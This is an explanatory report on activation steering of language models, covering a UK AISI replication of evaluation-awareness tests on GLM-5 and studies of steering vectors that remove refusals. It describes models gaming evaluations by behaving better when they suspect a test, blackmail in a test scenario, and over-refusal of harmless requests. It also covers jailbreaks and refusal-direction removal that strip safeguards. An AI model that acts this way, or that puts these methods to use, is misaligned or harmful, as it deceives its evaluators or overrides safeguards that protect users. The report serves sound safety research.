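A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. The team used the same blackmail scenario as Anthropic, steered all the layers at once, and checked that the model could still do mathematics and call tools. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that some control vectors changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector made from Hua and co-authors' prompts. (Smith's article is an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so its details deserve some caution.)

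One control came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none and made the model say much more often that it was being evaluated.

If steering had simply disrupted the model, it should have had a similar effect in both directions, so the shelf vector evidently overlaps with something that affects blackmail, test awareness or both. The result also weakens a possible defence of the emotion experiment, in which Anthropic measured the difference between adding each vector and subtracting it. That comparison cancels out general disruption, but not an accidental effect like the shelf vector's.

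The replication also found that a vector can have two effects that partly hide each other. Let $a$ be the share of replies in which the model mentions a test, $m_a$ the rate of misbehaviour in those replies, and $m_u$ the rate in the rest. The overall rate is

$$m = a\,m_a + (1-a)\,m_u$$

Suppose the model mentions a test in 60% of its replies and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in half of the others. The overall misbehaviour rate is 20%. If steering cuts the mentions to 20% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 40%, and the testers correctly conclude that test awareness had been lowering it. But if the vector also lowers $m_u$, the misbehaviour rate in replies that don't mention a test, from 50% to 25%, the overall rate stays at 20% and the testers see no effect. On GLM-5, some vectors did lower both the share of mentions and the misbehaviour rate in the remaining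 replies. Testers should therefore report the separate rates as well as the overall one, though even these miss any awareness the model doesn't mention.

Laboratories need many more unrelated vectors as controls, although Smith takes the findings as a reason to rely on them less. If a targeted vector is no different from the controls, it will still have the largest effect one time in four when there are three controls, and one time in 20 when there are 19. Trying several targeted vectors makes such a chance result more likely. With four of them and four controls, one of the targeted vectors would have the largest effect half the time. The Opus 4.6 card's description of the method mentions "several" random vectors but doesn't give a number.

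The replication doesn't show that Anthropic's results are wrong. In the Opus audits, the successful vector had a clearly larger effect than the controls, and GLM-5 is a different model and may respond differently. According to Smith, the UK team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal models gaming their evaluations. But a rise in misbehaviour after steering is now weaker evidence that the model had behaved better because it suspected a test, and the lack of a rise is not much evidence that it behaves the same when it isn't being tested.

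There may be better methods than steering a model to believe it is not being tested. The UK team also tried vectors meant to change what the model thinks the test is for, such as measuring its safety or its abilities. In early results, these seemed to work at least as well. If testers can change the test instead, they avoid a vector's side effects. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open-weight models depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked, and that removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models.

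### Whether models notice the steering

A model that could detect steering might treat it as a sign of a test, which would defeat the purpose of the steering. In late 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied detection with a method called concept injection, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey made a steering vector for a concept such as bread, added it to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

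The best models in the tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time. Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time when asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, according to *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, a news report on the study. The effect disappeared if the researchers added the vector at a layer that was too early or too late.

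Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reported that the models never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below about 3%, so the 20% success rate is very unlikely to be the result of lucky guesses.

The meaning of these results is less clear. A model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread, so it could name the concept without having detected anything. A steering vector can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) suggests that this bias may explain apparent successes on yes-or-no questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can check for the bias by asking the steered model unrelated questions whose answer is plainly no.

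Attempts to repeat the result on open-weight models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a search over many layers and strengths that found no case meeting Lindsey's strict definition. The same post mentions that Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a partial effect, in which large open models detected that something was wrong but could not identify it. When those models guessed the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple".

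Detection rates seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded and how the model has learned to talk about itself. In one 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, explaining how a model might have access to its earlier hidden states raised the detection rate to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In another experiment, removing the directions involved in refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, so some may fail the test because they deny having noticed anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates without false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was in the assistant role it had learned in post-training.

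In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter test of introspection, one that rules out the possibility that the model is simply reacting to something odd. In their experiments, models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of the input text, which suggests that the models detect anomalies in general rather than steering in particular.

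That difference is crucial for philosophical questions about self-knowledge, but it may matter much less for safety testing. A vague sign that something is wrong could make a model suspicious even if it doesn't know that someone has altered its activations. This may be part of the reason the shelf vector made GLM-5 mention evaluations, although the vector had this effect in only one direction, which a simple reaction to anything odd wouldn't explain.

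Shiller (2026) reviews a year of this research in *LLM Introspection*, published in December with code from Eleos AI Research, and repeats several of the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller describes the results as fairly messy and finds that simpler explanations account for much of what looks like introspection. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection, but thinks researchers with access to the leading models now have to show that those models differ from the open ones.

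### What outsiders can't check

Customers of a closed model can't run that experiment, because they can ask the model whether it detects an injected thought but can't inject one. The best evidence for detection comes from Claude models, so only Anthropic and anyone it gives sufficient access can repeat the experiments behind it.

Outsiders also can't check the tests for evaluation awareness. They can read that a vector increased misuse in an audit, but they can't add 50 more controls, try other strengths, or run the experiment on the released version of the model. They also can't find out whether a vector about bookshelves would have had the same effect on Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, but steering a model requires a different kind of access from talking to it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports the steering experiments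 among the in-house tests.

Open-weight models only partly fill the gap. The UK team used them to find a weakness in the method, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for several. But a vector made for GLM-5 can't be moved directly to Claude, and findings may not carry over either, since an attempt to replicate Lindsey's results on Llama failed.

A developer could make its results easier to check without releasing the weights by publishing the effect of every control vector, repeating the main experiment on the final version of the model, and letting a government team choose some of the vectors. The team would only need to send the developer pairs of sentences and receive the scored transcripts.

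## Evidence on beneficial and harmful uses

Reversing the sign of a steering vector that strengthens a behaviour usually weakens that behaviour, and at the model's last layer the reversal is exact. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often can therefore also be used to make it refuse them less often. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which presents a way to build safety vectors, warns of this and recommends separate safeguards that check the model's output.

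Better steering methods tend to help both beneficial and harmful uses. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) describes a way to clean steering vectors so that they change behaviour more effectively. With their signs reversed, the cleaned vectors made Qwen2.5 7B comply at least partly with 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% for ordinary vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 40% and 33%. The tests used only 50 and 100 requests, so either gap could be due to chance, although compliance was higher with the cleaned vectors on both models.

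### Steering only when a condition holds

The experiments on toxicity and truthfulness mostly applied the same steering to every input, which works badly for refusals. When researchers added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, it refused a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoided this by using two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model to refuse, and the condition vector $c$ decides when to push:

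$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v$$

Here $f(h)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, the program measures how closely the activation $h$ aligns with $c$, essentially by taking the absolute value of the cosine between them, and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose $c$ is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. An activation of (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 and triggers the refusal vector, while (1, 3) has a cosine of 0.32 and does not. Once triggered, the steering continues for the rest of the reply.

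Lee and colleagues made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones. They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
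| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, which had more thorough safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering therefore brought weakly protected models to roughly the same level without retraining.

Conditions can also cover a single subject, such as legal advice or hate speech, and engineers can combine conditions. Reversing the test gives a rule like "refuse anything that isn't about health", which a company could use to limit an assistant to its job. This worked better for subjects that differ sharply from other subjects. Reversing the sign of the behaviour vector, rather than the test, removed refusals for chosen subjects.

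In later tests reported in *AlphaSteer* (2025), ordinary mathematics questions fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the steered models refused them and scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead reports that the condition often didn't trigger, so toxicity fell only a little, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested conditional steering against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The steering mostly turned the replies into repetitive text that was neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. The judge counted this text as compliance and scored the attacks as 100% successful.

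All three tests come from papers presenting rival methods, so there was less reason to tune this one carefully. Still, the mathematics result shows a weakness that tuning may not fix. The method has to sort every possible request using one threshold on one direction, including kinds of request missing from the examples.

### Refusing fewer harmless requests

Steering can also correct models that refuse too much. HeadEdit, for example, got Qwen3 4B to answer more harmless requests while refusing at least as many unsafe ones. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tried a vector that pushes the model towards compliance on every input. It lowered refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% on Llama 2 7B, from 2% to zero on Llama 3 8B, and from 18% to 1% on Gemma 7B.

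They also tested a vector that makes a model answer in JSON, a standard data format. The share of answers in valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. Neither vector came from harmful examples, and the JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety.

Both vectors nevertheless made the models easier to misuse. Xiong and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and three automated jailbreak programs, which repeatedly rewrite a request until the model complies. The programs could send text to the models but could not control the steering. Their success rate against the steered models rose above 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%.

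This is probably because refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens. A vector that favours "Sure", or the opening bracket of a JSON answer, makes "I'm sorry" less likely, and the model then tends to continue as it began. A small loss of resistance also matters more when a program can make repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 5% raises the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds from about 39% to about 92%.

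### The refusal direction and open-weight models

Refusals are fragile partly because they can depend largely on one direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

For open-weight models, this means that refusal training works when people use the model as its developer intended, but offers hardly any protection against someone determined to remove it. The developer can't suspend that person's account, filter the replies or take the weights back. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so steering didn't create this problem. Safeguards that don't rely on refusal should hold up better. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, a steering vector can't supply the knowledge that the model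 never acquired.

Arditi and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to larger or proprietary models. They are also unsure whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger. Later studies found several independent directions that affect refusal, so "one direction" is better treated as a useful approximation than as a full account of the mechanism.

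### Vectors that weaken safeguards by accident

Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to open-weight models and raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. Steering with sparse autoencoder features that had harmless labels raised it by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters and came from families including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3.

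The version of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR gives smaller figures for random vectors, 1% to 13%, and describes the features as about as harmful as random vectors instead of more harmful. Both versions report that random vectors do some damage, but how much is uncertain.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labelled "Portugal" made it write in Portuguese, as expected, but also made it answer some requests that it normally refused. Of 1,000 features, 353 each made the model answer at least five of 100 harmful requests, but the most damaging one made it answer only 35. Different features worked on different requests, so a developer can't simply list the dangerous features and block them.

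Steering vectors for ordinary behaviours can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak prompts. Steering alone usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with a jailbreak, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50.

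In the most striking example, a vector for self-awareness raised the share of requests to which Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered the rate of harmful answers, but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. A lower rate can therefore mean only that the model has become less willing to answer any request.

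Researchers disagree about whether the refusal direction explains all this. Li and colleagues measured the cosine between each vector and that direction. In five of the six models, this cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success of one jailbreak. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Judging from the reported statistics, the analysis included only about nine vectors per model, but a pattern this strong in five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

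Korznikov and colleagues doubt that overlap with the refusal direction explains their results. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.016. Also, a vector that switched off refusal in general should make the model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse, but their vectors didn't.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with the refusal direction is a good warning sign, but most of the effect must have another cause. The vector may affect other directions involved in refusal, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

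### Repairing a vector, and what the repair costs

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use training to look for the harmful part of a steering vector. They learn a direction $r$ and remove the vector's component along it, much as HeadEdit does with the final state.

Training adjusts $r$ to restore the refusals that the original vector suppressed. The repaired vector must still have nearly the same effect as the original on prompts about the intended behaviour, and it must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely than they are without steering.

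The tests used vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the behaviours and seven attack scenarios, with the worst single case in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
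| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models slightly to considerably safer than without steering. It also worked against three kinds of attack that the training hadn't included.

The repair had modest side effects. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by up to 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model. The vectors kept their full effect on average in the two smaller models, but steering Qwen2.5 14B towards a behaviour became about a quarter weaker. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits on the training in a test on Llama, wrongful refusals rose by 50 points.

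The results also show that reversing a vector doesn't always reverse its effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the original vectors and subtracting them both made many jailbreaks more successful, so an engineer can't assume that a vector is safe because its opposite is dangerous.

This defence helps a company avoid accidentally weakening its model when steering, but it won't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person won't repair the vector.

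*Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5 32B to notice steering, a possible defence against deliberate misuse, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it complied with 23% of them, compared with 1% before the training. Under the strongest steering tested, it complied with 55%, compared with 19% for the original model. The extra fine-tuning probably undid some of the safety training.

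### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow fault

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on flawed data. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can cause it too. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations, and used the average to steer the original models without changing their weights.

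They gave each version 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and counted the replies that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
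| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

On a second benchmark, steering again ranked above fine-tuning in all six models. The steered models' replies also contained less stray code than the fine-tuned models', which made them easier to read. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen3.5 27B. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not have these effects, so the flaws in the training data mattered, not just adding a vector.

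The comparison with fine-tuning is not entirely fair, because Cao and colleagues made the vectors several times longer than the average change that fine-tuning had caused. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, the vector at its natural length produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. The rate rose to 37% with a longer vector and fell to zero at the greatest length, where the model no longer wrote coherent text. The experiment therefore shows that amplifying the change caused by fine-tuning can do more harm than the original change.

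"Misalignment" is also a doubtful term for what they measured. Emergent misalignment originally meant that a model gave disturbing answers to innocent questions, sometimes while still refusing harmful requests. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the scores may mostly show that the model refuses less often, which even random vectors can cause to some extent. A 2025 experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan, which Cao and colleagues describe, provides better evidence for the broader claim. In that experiment, vectors for writing vulnerable code led to harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions.

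Few engineers would deliberately build a vector from insecure code, but anyone who turns a fine-tuned model into a vector, as Kunda and colleagues do, could carry over an unnoticed fault from the training data.

### Steering that users don't know about

The company running an assistant could also steer it in ways users wouldn't like. For example, a hotel could make its assistant recommend the hotel's restaurant slightly more often, without telling guests. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that users can't tell this steering from the model's own tendencies.

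The formal argument is short. Suppose a model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$, and the operator would prefer $q_t$. The operator can get exactly that by changing the logits:

$$z'_t = z_t + \ln\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

If a model gives two restaurants a probability of 50% each and the operator wants 60% and 40%, the operator can add 0.18 to the first restaurant's logit and subtract 0.22 from the second's. Another company could train a model that gives 60% and 40% without steering. The two systems would produce any given text equally often, so nobody could tell from conversations alone, however many they had, which company had used steering.

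This proof is correct, but it shows only that outsiders can't locate the cause of a bias. They may still be able to detect the bias itself. For example, an auditor could ask an assistant to compare two brands hundreds of times, swapping their order, and see whether it keeps favouring one. The proof also assumes that the operator can choose a new adjustment for every context. An operator who uses a fixed vector at the last layer has far less freedom. An auditor who could see the probabilities with and without steering could look for the vector's constant effect on the odds.

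The source of the bias may matter little to a guest, because the recommendation is equally misleading either way. It matters more for deciding whether the developer who trained the model or the hotel that runs it is responsible.

Camargo states that the paper demonstrates what is feasible and presents no evidence of actual misconduct. The nearest real example it gives is watermarking, in which a company slightly changes the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. This shows that companies can adjust word probabilities in a large commercial service without obvious damage to the text, but not that any of them do so to promote products or opinions. Camargo also raises the possibility of a service that steers receptive users harder than resistant ones.

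Existing law covers parts of the problem. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when they distort people's behaviour and cause harm in the ways the law specifies. It may be hard to show that a tiny push on each of a million users meets that test. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose some information about how they rank and recommend content. Camargo treats this requirement as a model for future rules about assistants, not as a duty that already covers every form of steering. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission guidance calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship could affect how consumers understand a recommendation. This seems to apply to paid recommendations however the company produces them, though the exact duties depend on the case.

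To make hidden steering easier to check, Camargo suggests that operators publish a signed cryptographic record of the model and steering settings they are running. Auditors could then confirm that an operator hadn't changed either one after an inspection. People would still have to decide whether the settings were fair.

### What steering adds to prompting and fine-tuning

A dishonest operator can make a model favour its own restaurant without steering, by writing a hidden instruction or fine-tuning the model on glowing reviews. A hidden instruction is the easiest method, but users sometimes get a model to reveal one. Steering and fine-tuning leave no such text to reveal, so steering is no more secret from users than fine-tuning.

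Steering's main advantage for such an operator is flexibility. The company can vary the strength by user or by day, apply steering only to certain subjects, and switch it off before an inspection, all under the same model name. Fine-tuning would require keeping several versions of the model, or several sets of LoRA matrices, and switching between them. Hidden instructions can be changed just as quickly, but a strength setting offers finer control than wording.

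For someone who wants harmful answers, access to the model matters more than technique. Steering adds little to what the public can do with closed models, since outsiders can only send them text. With an open-weight model, a person can use prompting, fine-tuning or steering, and steering may need less data and computation than fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, in which steering a model's persona drew out harmful behaviour more effectively than prompting.

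Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can happen even when the training data is ordinary and harmless. With either method, a company should repeat its safety tests on the system it is going to run, with the vectors or new weights in place, because passing them beforehand is only weak evidence that the modified model is safe.

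### Publishing methods and weights

Arditi and colleagues defend publishing their work on the grounds that people already knew how to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. They concede that their method makes this slightly easier, but don't think it substantially changes the risk of releasing weights. They also argue that policymakers need to know how weak current safeguards are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their findings, but decided to release their code so that researchers could develop safer methods. Li and Kasneci's repair followed within months and builds directly on that work.

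One reason for restriction is that making misuse easier brings in people who wouldn't otherwise have bothered. Another is that defences may arrive late or, like the repair, fail to help against deliberate misuse. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models of the time couldn't do much harm, but that argument gets weaker as models improve, and they warned that the risk could become significant in the near future.

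Keeping steering methods secret probably achieves little now, because thousands of people know the basic method, which is to subtract one average activation from another. The case for withholding ready-made vectors or detailed recipes for removing safeguards is stronger, since other researchers can usually check a result without them.

Releasing weights is the more important decision because nobody can reverse it. A developer should assume that some users will remove the refusals, and consider what the model could then help them do. The benefits of open research easily justify releasing a model that would mostly help with rude jokes and bad advice. But if the model could give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, refusal training isn't a good enough reason to consider release safe.

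Withholding a model's weights makes it harder for outsiders to strip its safeguards, but also harder for them to discover what its owner has done to it. The UK team could test Anthropic's use of control vectors only because GLM-5's weights were open. Open weights also make hidden steering easier to catch, since an auditor can run the original model and compare it with the version a company is serving.
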